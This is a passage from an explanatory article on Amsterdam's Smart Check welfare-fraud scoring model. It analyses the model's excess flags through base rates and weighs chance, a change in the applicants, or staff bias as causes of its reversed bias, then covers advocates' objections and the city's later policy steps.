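The excess of flags has a likely explanation. More than half of the past cases in the training data had merited investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose exactly half of the training cases merited investigation, compared with 7% of real applications. An applicant with a score of 0.56 would then have these odds of meriting investigation:

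$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096$$

This is about a 9% chance, so the model would be wrong about most people who scored just over the threshold. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not settle on a cause. It could be due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, also a 22% difference, it would appear only about one time in thirty. The relative difference alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the bias was real.

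The applicants may also have changed. The data scientists set their weights using old investigations. If non-Dutch applicants in 2023 resembled Dutch ones more closely than those records suggested, the correction would have gone too far. Either chance or a change in the applicants would support de Koning's request for more time.

The apparent bias against Dutch applicants may also have come from the staff who checked the flags, and testing more applications would not settle this. The city counted a flag as wrong if its staff found nothing that merited investigation, so the test was reliable only if they judged everyone alike. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 50 in each group really merit investigation. If staff are stricter with the non-Dutch group and mistakenly confirm ten more of its flags, the city will count 50 wrongful flags for Dutch applicants and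 only 40 for the others. The staff's bias against non-Dutch applicants would then look like the model's bias against Dutch ones. This might also explain why the caseworkers themselves had seemed biased against Dutch applicants, but nobody has shown that it does.

A better experiment could separate these explanations. The city could randomly assign applications to the model or to caseworkers, then have investigators examine a random sample from each group, including unflagged applications. The investigators would not know the applicant's nationality or whether the model or a caseworker had flagged the case.

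The city and the journalists knew all 15 inputs and could see how each affected the score, but they found the reversed bias only by counting the mistakes in each group. Even with an accurate explanation of every score, they could not tell whether the applicants, the staff or luck had changed the result.

### The objection to the purpose

Many representatives of welfare recipients thought the city was trying to solve the wrong problem. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, says that "everyone was against it" from the start. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that had not kept up with prices, the duty to report every change in circumstances, and the distrust recipients felt from officials. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients with their cases, feared that a model would make mistakes harder to correct because officials could hide behind it.

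The city can argue that someone has to check applications, and that the 3% fraud rate understates Smart Check's possible benefit because it was also meant to find honest mistakes before they turned into debts. Van der Vliet agrees that the existing process discriminates too. But the city's reasons for checking applications don't justify scoring every applicant on the basis of other people's past investigations. De Zwart doubts that it is fair to use such data to judge what someone will do in future.

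Another pilot could not settle this disagreement, because a fair and accurate model would have removed the council's fear of discrimination but not its objection to using so much personal data to find a small number of cases. More safeguards might not have persuaded recipients either. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that offering benefit recipients a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in welfare AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

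### What the city has done since

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. A draft letter to the council from 2024, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, proposed the more useful step of adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias affected whom the city's staff investigated. Random checks would provide some of the evidence that Smart Check lacked, because they include people whom nobody suspected. The letter also describes a rule that a second employee must check every decision on an application, which will not help much if both employees share a bias.

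The Amsterdam City Council's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) also abolished the Participation Council. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* present the Participation Council's "valuable input" on Smart Check as an example for other projects. The Participation Council improved the list of inputs, but its main advice was to stop, and the city rejected that advice for 20 months.

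De Zwart had suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The city has since moved a little in that direction. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, since July 2025 it has used a program that picks out requests from people on low incomes who qualify for relief from city taxes. An official still makes the final decision. The program can speed up help for people who ask for it, but it does not look for those who never apply.
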